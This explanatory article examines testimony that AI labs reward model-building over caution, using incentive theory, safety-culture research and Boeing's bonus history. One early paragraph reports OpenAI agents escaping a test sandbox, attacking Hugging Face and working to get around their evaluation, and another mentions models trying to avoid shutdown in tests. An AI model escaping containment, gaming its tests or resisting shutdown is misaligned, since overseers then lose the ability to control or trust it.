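# The claim that AI labs reward model-building over safety work: the September 2026 Palisade testimonials

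## What the researchers said in the Palisade videos, and how the companies answered

At the end of September 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep advanced AI under control, published a series of video interviews with current and former researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The researchers talk mostly about the dangers of AI, especially systems that humans can no longer control. Palisade shared the testimonials exclusively with Reuters, which reported on 29 September that the researchers also complained that AI labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution.

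All three companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable AI models. Much of their work is model-building, which covers everything aimed at a more capable model or a new product, from research on training methods to the launch. Safety work aims to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Mary Phuong, who appears in the videos, does safety work at Google DeepMind. According to *Mary Phuong*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she works on security and monitoring so that a model used inside the company could not cause severe harm or sabotage even if it had ended up with the wrong aims.

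Palisade has its own position in the argument, and it found the speakers, interviewed them and chose which recordings to publish. That does not make the interviews unreliable. Palisade Research says it studies the offensive cyber capabilities of AI and the controllability of frontier models, and it describes its mission as helping people and institutions avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, it made the news in 2025 with tests in which certain models tried to avoid shutdown. Such results are intended partly for politicians. In a talk on the group's methods, *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, the speaker said that its work "needs to be bulletproof to stand for the Senate". Palisade set up a separate website for the interviews, frominside.ai, to take the researchers' worries directly to the public.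 In the site's FAQ, it says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over fears of runaway AI, as Hall describes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

The public was uneasy before the videos came out. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The attackers were agents, models that carry out long series of actions by themselves, and they had broken out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, the groups found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other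 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test assessed them and to get around it. The failure happened in a lab's own testing, before any release to customers, which is one reason people outside the labs became curious about how staff argue over risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on the industry to slow down in an essay published on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. In the week of the Reuters report, several prominent researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, published a paper urging policymakers to look into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. Both companies still launched new models that month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

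People disagree about how much human involvement "recursive self-improvement" allows. Reuters defines it as continuous learning with little or no human involvement. By that definition it had not arrived by October, when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the industry was "pretty far from the end state", as quoted in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*. He added that agents already work alongside researchers in parts of model development. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, opposes giving AI control over the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but regards using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice that policymakers should not treat as a disease. So of two researchers who both "urge caution" about self-improving AI, one may only want people to keep the final say, while the other may want the lab to stop using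 its models to speed up its own research.

### The wording of the claim

Deepa Seetharaman wrote the Reuters report, which several news sites carried. The English text, published by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, covers the complaint in a single sentence. It reports that the employees in the videos said that "AI labs celebrated employees building new models more than those who urge caution".

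Reuters gives no speaker's name or quotation for that sentence, and "they" may mean two people or a dozen. The lack of a name is noticeable because Reuters does name the speakers who estimated the risk of extinction, talked about racing and criticized company leaders, although the reporter may have been condensing a point that several people made in different words. The complaint was also a minor part of the story. None of the three summary points above the text mentions rewards; they cover the race between companies, the need to rein in self-improving AI and the argument for slowing down whatever competitors do. SMARTmania and Punto Informatico also describe the videos, but they leave the complaint out and focus on extinction, the suspicion of marketing and why the speakers stay in their jobs, so the claim appears in the press only as a Reuters paraphrase.

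The meaning of a paraphrase like this depends heavily on single words, and "celebrated" is the least definite of them. It usually suggests praise, such as a launch party, the chief executive's congratulations or a good reputation among colleagues, and it need not include money. A reward in the wider sense is anything a company gives that its staff value, including pay, promotion, additional staff, computing power and a say in decisions as well as praise. A lab might pay a safety researcher the same as a colleague who trains models but praise only launches, or it might praise safety research warmly but give it little computing power. Whoever made the remark may have meant all these kinds of reward, but the word does not make that clear. The French version, which Reuters produced by machine translation, makes a broader claim because it uses the verb *valorisaient*, roughly "valued", and a company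 can value people in many ways without celebrating them.

The comparison is also difficult because its two groups can overlap. "Employees building new models" are defined by their job, but people in any job may be among "those who urge caution" if they argue inside the company for delay, for limits or for no release at all. Some model-builders urge caution; Seetharaman notes that researchers who build the new models are among those who worry that society is not ready for them. A number of the speakers do safety work, but "those who urge caution" are not the same group as safety staff, because some safety work does not involve arguing for caution. If the monitoring that Phuong works on succeeds, Google DeepMind can use powerful models internally with less risk, and perhaps sooner. Punto Informatico similarly finds that the label "AI safety" covers people doing technical research to keep models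 controllable, people pressing politically for a slowdown, and people who use the term to reassure investors.

The sentence could therefore be a complaint about work or about dissent. The first complaint is that the lab gives more credit for a better model than for a better safety test. The second is that the lab thinks less of a person who argues against a release than of one who helps make it happen. If a company celebrated every new monitoring tool but left anyone who objected to a launch out of the next meeting, only the complaint about dissent would be fair. Read literally, the Reuters wording is closer to that complaint. It is the more serious charge because it concerns safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that decide how an organisation treats risk when no rule settles the matter. Staff who see that objections go unrewarded may keep the next one to themselves, and a generous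 budget for safety research would not by itself change that.

The charge as worded is mild, since labs could celebrate one group "more than" another and still celebrate the cautious to some degree. It does not imply that anybody has lost a job, a promotion or a friend for speaking up. It is also vague about place and time. "AI labs" may refer to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, both, or the industry as the speakers know it. "Celebrated" may describe the present, with the past tense used only because the speech is reported, or it may describe the companies as former employees remember them from two or more years earlier. The difference matters for a company like OpenAI, which has changed a great deal since 2024.

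### Who spoke, and how Palisade found them

Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 of them by about 1 October, according to SMARTmania's account of the FAQ. Reuters does not specify how many of the 22 it saw. Reuters, SMARTmania and Punto Informatico together identify six participants. Reuters also quotes a seventh person, Rosie Campbell, but does not make clear whether she spoke in a video or to the reporter.

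| Person | Connection with a frontier lab | Position in September 2026 | Where the remarks come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | OpenAI, current | Alignment research engineer | Video |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind, current | Research scientist | Video |
| Mary Phuong | Google DeepMind, current | Research scientist in a safety team | Video |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, former | Co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, an AI nonprofit | Video and Reuters interview |
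| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, former governance researcher | Executive director of the AI Futures Project, a research group | Video and Reuters interview |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic, former (information security) | Executive director of Palisade Research | Video |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, former policy researcher, left in 2024 | Managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the possible moral status of AI | Quoted by Reuters; video or interview not specified |

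None of the sources describes any of the seven as a person whose job is, or was, to train more capable models. Such people, whom the labs supposedly celebrate, could report whether they feel as celebrated as the complaint suggests. Some may be among the speakers whom the three outlets do not name. The list also offers very little on Anthropic. The only participant from that company is Ladish, who runs the organisation that made the videos. SMARTmania calls him a former employee, but according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), he helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his own consulting company, Gordian. A consultant may see a lot of a client's security arrangements but little of how it treats its research staff. In practice, the testimony therefore concerns OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is also how Reuters presents it.

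Palisade's FAQ, as relayed by SMARTmania, acknowledges that the group approached people through its own contacts, that those who accepted were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Each of these produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who spoke differ from those who didn't.

The size of such a distortion is easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 researchers and that 20 of them think it gives too little credit to caution. Palisade invites all 100. Half of the 20 accept, because they have a grievance to air, and so does one in twenty of the other 80. That makes ten speakers with the grievance and four without it:

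10 / (10 + 4) ≈ 71%

A view held by one in five researchers at the lab is held by seven in ten of those on camera, even though nobody has said anything untrue. Recruiting through personal contacts would probably raise that share further, since friends of an organisation that worries about AI are likely to worry about it too.

But the videos may also understate employees' concern. A current employee who criticises an employer on a public website takes a risk, and the people with the strongest grievances may have the most to lose. Kokotajlo told Reuters that many of his former colleagues had contacted him privately with their worries since the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests there is more concern inside OpenAI than the videos show, but the evidence is second-hand and comes from a prominent critic of the company, and the worries he mentions are about AI in general rather than about who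 gets the credit.

The large share of safety staff in the sample is harder to evaluate. They are well placed to see what happens when somebody argues for delay, because they often do so themselves. But they also have a personal interest, since they are judging how much their own group is valued, and few departments think they are valued too highly. If one of them had described a particular event, such as a launch that management celebrated in the same week that it dismissed a warning, the selection would matter much less, because a biased sample can exaggerate how common something is but doesn't make a first-hand account false. The Reuters paraphrase includes no such event. It gives only a general judgement, and the sample provides no basis for estimating how many of their colleagues share it.

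### What else they said

The speakers mostly discussed the size of the danger in the videos. Nanda put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high"; Irving compared the odds to a coin toss. Cerón Uribe said that the frontier labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". A later article on Phuong's interview, Amar Ujala's *'AI से दूर ही रहे परिवार तो अच्छा'*, reports her concern that methods for making AI safe are not advancing as fast as the technology, though she does not regard extinction as certain. These remarks explain why the speakers want caution, but they are not evidence about how a lab treats those who ask for it. Safety methods could lag because companies reward them too little or because the problem is hard, and Phuong's reported comments do not show which.

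Campbell said that some of the labs are constantly reorganising, which in her view makes it even harder to prepare for self-improving AI. She also said that before she left OpenAI in 2024, its teams were becoming more cut off from one another and it was getting harder to shape the direction of the technology. If a say in decisions counts as a reward, this is testimony that OpenAI was giving less of it to at least one member of its policy staff. The support is limited, because Campbell was describing influence rather than celebration and her account of OpenAI stops in 2024. Her loss of influence also doesn't show that model-builders gained any, since most people in a company probably find it harder to affect the whole as it grows and divides into separate teams.

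In interviews with Reuters, Irving and Kokotajlo discussed the companies' leaders. Irving was unimpressed by the executives' new enthusiasm for restraint. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'", he said. He argued that the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, in which nobody can slow down unless everybody does, and said any one of them could simply stop. Kokotajlo said leaders have persuaded themselves that they are the good guys and that the situation would be even worse if they stopped unilaterally.

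If Kokotajlo is right about that belief, it would help explain the complaint without any ill will by management. An executive who thinks the world is safer with their company in the lead will see a new model as a contribution to safety. To that executive, an employee who asks for a delay is asking for something that makes the world more dangerous, so there is little reason to celebrate the request. The belief may also lead labs to treat some kinds of caution differently from others. Amodei and Altman have publicly endorsed the idea of the whole industry slowing down together, but a proposal that one lab hold back a model while competitors carry on conflicts with the belief Kokotajlo describes. However, he was interpreting other people's motives as an outsider, more than two years after he left OpenAI.

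Some of the speakers' remarks fit less well with the idea that the companies have no time for caution. Asked why he stays, Nanda said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces existential risk, and that the companies will not stop building these systems because he walks out. By his account, Google DeepMind employs him to do safety work he considers worthwhile, and it still employs him while he talks about extinction on a public website. This is evidence against any suggestion that the lab tolerates safety work only for show. It is only weak evidence against the complaint as Reuters worded it, because a company can pay for useful safety research without making heroes of the people who do it or who object to a launch. Someone who stays in a job also has a motive to think it worth doing. Ladish had similar fears but left Anthropic, according to SMARTmania, because he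 thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

Phuong went further and told viewers that they should certainly be suspicious of what she says, since a lab pays her. She was responding to the theory that talk of extinction is a form of advertising because it makes the product sound powerful enough to be worth buying. Her warning is fair in that context, and more candid than one usually hears from an interested party. But a salary gives employees a reason to flatter their employer, and the complaint that labs celebrate the wrong people is unflattering. If current employees were among those who made it, their pay is therefore a reason to take it somewhat more seriously. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the former employees, several of whom now lead organisations whose work rests on the view that AI is risky. Reuters attributes the complaint to "they", which covers both groups.

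### What the companies have said

The syndicated versions of Seetharaman's report include no comment from OpenAI or Google on the complaint. They also lack the usual statement that a company declined to comment or did not respond, so readers can't tell whether Reuters asked either company about it. The missing comment therefore doesn't show that either company avoided the question.

Seetharaman does report that executives have tried to allay the wider worries about self-improving AI, while President Trump presses for American technology to stay ahead of China's. Amodei's essay and Altman's agreement with it are among these attempts, but they address how fast the industry should move, not how either company treats an employee who wants it to move more slowly. A chief executive can sincerely hold a view about the industry's pace while running a company where staff are congratulated for launches.

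Google's leaders have since discussed the company's priorities in interviews. Pichai told Big Technology that Google was giving up short-term cloud revenue so that frontier AI development would have enough computing power. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the *Financial Times* in November that "being at the frontier is priority zero", according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He was talking about Google's place among its competitors and did not discuss which of his employees the company celebrates. In the same interview, he said that the company would keep humans in charge of AI that improves itself, because of concerns about losing control.

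## What incentive theory and other industries say about unequal rewards

A company can celebrate model-building more than caution without anyone deciding to. A launch happens on a known date, customers and reporters notice it, and a manager can name the people who did the work. If someone persuades the company to hold back a dangerous model, there is no event to celebrate. Colleagues never see the accident that was avoided, and some may reasonably doubt that there would have been one. Even a manager who valued both contributions equally would find it easier to thank the launch team publicly.

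In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) updated his 1975 management article on organisations that hope for one kind of behaviour but reward another. Universities, for example, want professors to teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. Kerr attributes this partly to managers' preference for simple, countable standards and partly to some parts of a job being more visible than others, since a publication is easier to demonstrate than a good lesson. Two of his business examples resemble the complaint in the Palisade videos. Managers hope that staff will be candid and raise bad news early, yet they often reward people who report good news and agree with the boss. They also hope for quality but reward teams that ship on schedule, even with defects.

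Visibility can also encourage caution. Kerr notes that a doctor who pronounces a sick patient healthy risks embarrassment and a malpractice suit, while a doctor who treats a healthy patient as sick risks little and may earn more. Doctors therefore lean towards caution, because a patient can trace a missed illness to one person. Staff who urge caution at a frontier lab would be in a stronger position if people could similarly trace the harm from a release to whoever had argued for it. That is hard when hundreds of employees have worked on a model and millions of people use it.

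Kerr chose his cases because they illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. He also allows for a less innocent explanation, which he calls hypocrisy. An organisation may be getting the behaviour it wants, whatever it claims to want. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defended the organisations Kerr had criticised. They argued that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. On that view, a lab might offer strong rewards for model-building to keep up with competitors and rely on its researchers' consciences for caution. This could work, but the lab would depend heavily on motives it does little to encourage.

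The rewards in Kerr's examples include prestige, career prospects and, for soldiers, going home. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), much of the later accounting research narrowed his idea of a reward system to incentive pay. The wider meaning fits a complaint about whom labs celebrate, and the theory below works equally well if "reward" means praise or influence.

### How a reward for one task can discourage another

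The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom model the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants several things from one employee but can't observe how hard the employee works at each. The employer sees only a measure of performance in each task, which equals the employee's effort plus some random error. Pay consists of a fixed amount plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The employee knows these rates and decides how much effort to give each task by weighing the pay against the fatigue and time involved.

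Random error already gives the employer a reason to reward tasks unequally. A bonus based on an unreliable measure turns part of the employee's income into a gamble, and people who dislike gambles want compensation for taking them. When the tasks don't compete for the employee's energy, the best rate for each one is

b = B / (1 + r·c·σ²)

Here B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the employee's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the random error. Suppose B, r and c all equal 1 for both building and safety, but the error variance is 0.25 for building and 4 for safety. The best rates are 1/1.25 = 0.8 for building and 1/5 = 0.2 for safety. The employer values extra effort on the two tasks equally but offers a rate four times as high for building.

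Tasks usually do compete, though, and a small example with invented numbers shows what follows. Let a researcher put effort e₁ into building and e₂ into safety, for rewards of b₁ and b₂ per unit of effort. Her personal cost is

½(e₁² + e₂²) + 0.5·e₁·e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the one before. The last term makes the tasks compete, because the harder she already works at building, the more an hour of safety work costs her. She chooses the efforts that maximise her reward minus her cost:

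b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − 0.5·e₁·e₂

If she does some of both, a little more effort on either task must bring in exactly as much as it costs. Otherwise she could do better by changing her effort. Taking the derivative with respect to each effort gives two conditions:

b₁ = e₁ + 0.5·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + 0.5·e₁

Solving them together gives

e₁ = (b₁ − 0.5·b₂) / 0.75

e₂ = (b₂ − 0.5·b₁) / 0.75

If the reward for building is fixed at 1, safety effort becomes (b₂ − 0.5) / 0.75, which is positive only if b₂ is above 0.5. Effort can't be negative, so if b₂ is 0.5 or less, she does no safety work and puts one unit of effort into building.

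| Reward for safety (b₂) | Building effort (e₁) | Safety effort (e₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A company that rewards safety half as well as building therefore gets no safety work from this researcher. This can happen even if she likes the work and thinks it useful, because she is already working hard at building and the first bit of safety work adds enough strain to cancel out its reward. When the safety reward rises to 0.8, she does half as much safety work as building. A moderate gap in reward produces a larger gap in effort, so even the mild charge that labs celebrate builders "more than" the cautious could matter in practice.

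The company could also keep the safety reward the same and reduce the reward for building. With b₂ at 0.5, cutting b₁ from 1 to 0.8 raises safety effort from zero to 0.13. For a lab, this would mean celebrating launches less, which is easier than inventing a good measure of accidents that did not happen.

How much of this carries over depends on how strongly the tasks compete. If the 0.5 in the cost formula were zero, the effort on each task would equal its reward, and celebrating launches would not reduce safety work. If it were 1, the researcher would work only on whichever task was rewarded more. Holmstrom and Milgrom spend much of their article on that extreme case. They show that when an employer badly needs something it can't measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonuses, even for work it can measure. Any bonus would draw all the employee's attention to the measurable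 task, whereas employees on a fixed wage are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores make the same argument.

Doing one task may also make another less burdensome for the employee. A researcher who has trained a model might find it easier to test that model for dangerous behaviour, and a reward for training would then encourage some testing as well. The theory doesn't predict this effect merely because safety research benefits the company's products.

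### From one researcher to a whole lab

Frontier labs employ separate safety staff and don't usually ask one person to both train models and make them safe. This is much like what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. In their analysis, the employer should put easy-to-measure tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. It can then offer strong incentives in the first job and weaker ones in the second, without drawing anyone away from the hard-to-measure work.

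By this reasoning, even a well-run lab would offer bigger bonuses for launches than for safety research. But the theory is no reason to think less of safety staff or to pay them less overall, since higher base salaries can make up for smaller bonuses.

If a lab has separate teams for safety and model-building, researchers still have to choose which to join. Those who could work on either will compare what the teams offer. If model-building brings more prestige and better prospects, they face the same choice in planning a career that the example describes within one working week. The safety team may then lose many of the most able candidates, even if everyone on it works hard.

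The other difficulty is that effort on safety is directly valuable in the theory, but a safety researcher who discovers that a model behaves dangerously has only produced a warning. Somebody else, perhaps a manager whose reputation depends on the launch, decides what to do about it. Rewarding safety research more would not help much if that manager had every reason to ignore the results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that they exaggerate how freely an employer can divide up work, since the quality of a product can't always be separated from the making of it. Caution can't always be separated from building a model either. The people training a model may be the first to see it do something strange, and a safety team can't notice it for them. Speaking up takes time, may annoy colleagues and could delay the project that everyone's bonus depends on. The example with one researcher and two tasks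 is still fairly realistic for these employees, who are among the people Reuters describes as urging caution.

The example's least realistic assumption is that people do safety work only for a reward. Many safety researchers care about the work itself, as Neel Nanda suggested when he explained why he stays at Google DeepMind. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for such motives, and they are easy to add here. Suppose the researcher gets satisfaction worth 0.8 from each unit of safety effort, and the company rewards only building, at a rate of 1. Her satisfaction replaces b₂, and she again chooses 0.8 of building and 0.4 of safety. So a lab can get a good deal of safety work from committed people without celebrating them, which may be one reason the imbalance lasts.

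The company in this example would still do better to reward building less. If a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the company, and it can measure building perfectly but safety not at all, the best reward for building under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is 0.5, half of what that work is worth. Building effort then falls to 0.13 and safety effort rises to 0.73. The combined gain to the company and the researcher, including her satisfaction and subtracting her costs, rises from 0.96 to about 1.13.

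But suppose a unit of building is worth 3 to the company. The best reward for building is now 3, and the same researcher does no safety work despite caring about it. The company has made no mistake by its own standards. It counts harm to outsiders only as far as it expects to pay for that harm or cares about it for other reasons, so a reward system can suit a lab well and still be bad for the public. We can't tell from the theory which of these situations OpenAI or Google DeepMind is in, because that depends on what their leaders value.

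Paying people for each concern they raise may not be the right response for a lab. In some experiments, payment has weakened people's wish to do an interesting task for its own sake, although economists and psychologists disagree about how far the effect extends. Payment would also encourage people to raise trivial concerns. A lab could use rules instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that restrictions can replace incentives where performance is hard to measure, and a lab that requires certain tests before every release has less need to reward the person who asks for them. But nobody can write a rule for every danger in advance, and where no rule applies, a great deal depends on the organisation's safety culture.

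### What makes a safety culture

Research on safety culture comes largely from industries where a rare failure can kill many people. The psychologist James Reason, a pioneer of this research, argued in a 1997 book that organisations can build a safety culture through practical measures. He described five components of such a culture. An expert panel that examined Boeing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted them as its standard in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024.

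In a reporting culture, people tell the organisation about errors and near misses. A just culture makes this possible, because staff trust that they won't be punished for honest reports and know that they will be for reckless conduct. In a flexible culture, authority can pass in an emergency from the most senior person to the one who knows most about the problem. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from what people report and changes accordingly. Together, these produce an informed culture, in which the people in charge know what could currently go wrong.

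The complaint about AI labs mainly concerns reporting and justice. In Reason's account, a just culture encourages people to provide safety information and may even reward them for it. A lab that never punished warnings but never thanked anyone for them would fall somewhat short of this, though it would be far better than a lab where warnings damaged careers. The flexible component concerns influence, so a lab could praise its safety researchers generously and still fail on it if their judgement carried no extra weight after an alarming test result.

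Researchers usually try to measure this by asking employees about the "safety climate", meaning how seriously they think their workplace takes safety in practice. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many earlier studies, and it compares personal factors, such as what workers know about safety, with features of the workplace. Safe behaviour was most strongly related to safety knowledge and motivation, but accidents and injuries were most strongly related to the safety climate shared within a work group.

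That result supports the idea that colleagues' shared expectations matter as well as individual conscience. But it is an association, and the effect could run partly in the other direction, since workers who have just seen an accident will probably think less of their employer's attitude to safety. It also concerns injuries to workers, which happen often enough to count. A software company may have hardly any of these while its product endangers many people outside the company, so the finding is little help in estimating how much a better safety climate at an AI lab would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

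### Boeing

Boeing is a closer comparison because the danger lies in the product. After two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered the FAA to convene an expert panel. Over a year, its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, from line workers to executives.

The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees knew little about Boeing's safety programmes, and some distrusted the promised anonymity of its reporting system, Speak Up. They preferred to tell their managers. But a manager who decided salaries and promotions might also investigate safety reports from the same part of the company, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Boeing's slogan was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the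 panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening. An AI lab that invites staff to voice objections could easily have the same weakness.

Boeing's delegated staff are the most instructive comparison with the labs. The FAA authorises more than 1,000 of the company's employees to approve designs and carry out inspections on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but their duties sometimes require them to refuse what Boeing wants. The company had moved them into a separate organisation to protect their independence, and the panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines whom the company furloughs first. Some delegated staff said that after they raised concerns, their superiors' behaviour changed and they received assignments they hadn't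 asked for.

This evidence is much broader than the Palisade interviews, but it is still mostly a record of what people perceived. The panel did not count cases of retaliation, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them guarded.

The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. In 2023, Boeing based 75% of each business unit's bonus score on financial results and 25% on operational performance. It changed the formula after a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 over Oregon on 5 January 2024. The Advisors' Blog's *How Boeing’s Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024) quotes the details. Boeing raised operational performance to 60% of the score for its commercial aircraft business and limited its operational measures to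 safety and quality. Executives also stood to lose some or all of the performance-based shares in their long-term awards if the company failed to complete two safety projects on time.

The new weighting did not last. Boeing's *Proxy Statement* of March 2026 describes a single score for 2025 that decided the bonuses of executives and over 100,000 other employees. Financial results made up 80% of the score, and safety and "execution" goals shared the other 20%. Reason had warned that organisations often make safety a priority after a disaster, but often not for long, and Boeing's change fits that description.

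However, the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 60% applied to one business and the 2025 score covered the whole company. Boeing also lists first-time quality and safety among the drivers of its financial results, and reports that the FAA has restored some of Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft. Bonus weights alone therefore can't show whether its factories became more or less safe.

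Such bonuses are also a crude way to reward care. Boeing's measures for 2024 included reductions in rework and employee injuries, which managers can count. One of the two projects in the executives' long-term awards was to design and conduct a survey of safety culture, so executives could meet that goal whatever the survey found. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, such a bonus may draw attention to the safety tasks the company measures and away from those it doesn't.

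Investigators have since found more serious failings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that four bolts were missing from the door panel. Workers had opened the panel for a repair without completing the required paperwork, so no inspector checked it after they closed it the next day. The board also judged that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the accident and that the FAA had supervised the company ineffectively. These findings don't establish that bonuses caused the accident, since the failures in training and record-keeping might have occurred under a different pay formula.

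The FAA had already accepted all 53 of its panel's recommendations, according to its statement accompanying the *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The safety board nevertheless urged it to assess Boeing's safety culture, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The FAA replied that it had fundamentally changed its oversight since the accident.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one incident, similar to those on Kerr's list, a Boeing employee pressed one of the delegated staff to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

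Caution is harder to reward at AI labs than at Boeing. An inspector can establish that four bolts are missing from an aircraft, and everyone then agrees that somebody should have stopped it from leaving the factory. A researcher who wants to delay an AI model is often worried about behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and a good warning may look the same as a false alarm for years. Boeing also delivered 600 commercial aircraft in 2025, so it can count defects and compare one month with the next. A lab has much less data for such comparisons because it releases far fewer major models, each unlike the last.

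When Boeing's delegated staff inspect an aircraft, the law treats them as representatives of the FAA and requires them to act independently of the company. A safety researcher at an AI lab usually objects as an ordinary employee, and an executive can overrule the objection without breaking any law. Boeing's case suggests that legal standing doesn't remove the pressure from colleagues with a schedule to keep, but it does give the inspector an authority outside the company to appeal to.

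## Accounts and surveys of other lab employees

Complaints that AI labs put safety second predate the Palisade videos. Jan Leike made the best-known one when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He had been head of alignment and had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

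Leike compared safety with products and did not say which employees OpenAI celebrated. His remark is still close to the complaint in the videos, since a company that puts products first is likely to thank the people who make them. He based it partly on his own experience, as he also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, but he judged OpenAI's whole culture from the position of one team.

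Leike seems to have been willing to lose money by saying so. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out at the time that OpenAI had very strict non-disparagement agreements, and that anyone who explained a resignation was probably giving up millions of dollars in vested stock options. OpenAI released former employees from those terms later that month. A sceptic could question Leike's motives because he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he could have taken that job without risking the money.

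Two months before Leike resigned, the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the national security risks of advanced AI. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The number of people interviewed is little evidence of what the labs reward. The accusation closest to the Palisade complaint came from one person, who worried that an unnamed lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down work on more powerful systems.

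Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that some lab employees were extremely concerned about "how the incentives for management translate into key decisions". The problem arises when a manager whose reputation depends on a launch must also decide what to do about a warning. But Harris was summarising what others had told him. Gladstone also withheld their employers' names, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the concerns were about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

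In May 2025 CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals in Silicon Valley, some of them former employees of the companies they described. They said the companies were putting products ahead of research and safety checks and setting increasingly tight deadlines, according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025). Current and former Meta employees said the company had sidelined its fundamental research unit in favour of its generative AI group. If so, some of the people who lost standing there were AI researchers who had no particular wish to delay anything. Labs may celebrate whoever is closest to a launch, in which case the contrast between people who build models and people who urge caution is too broad.

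### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Their reasons varied, so the departures can't all count as evidence of one pattern.

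People who stayed in their jobs also spoke up. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in an added statement that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". His job title suggests that he isn't on a safety team, so he probably has less personal stake in how much his company values its safety teams. But he was describing pressure on the labs, not how they treat their staff.

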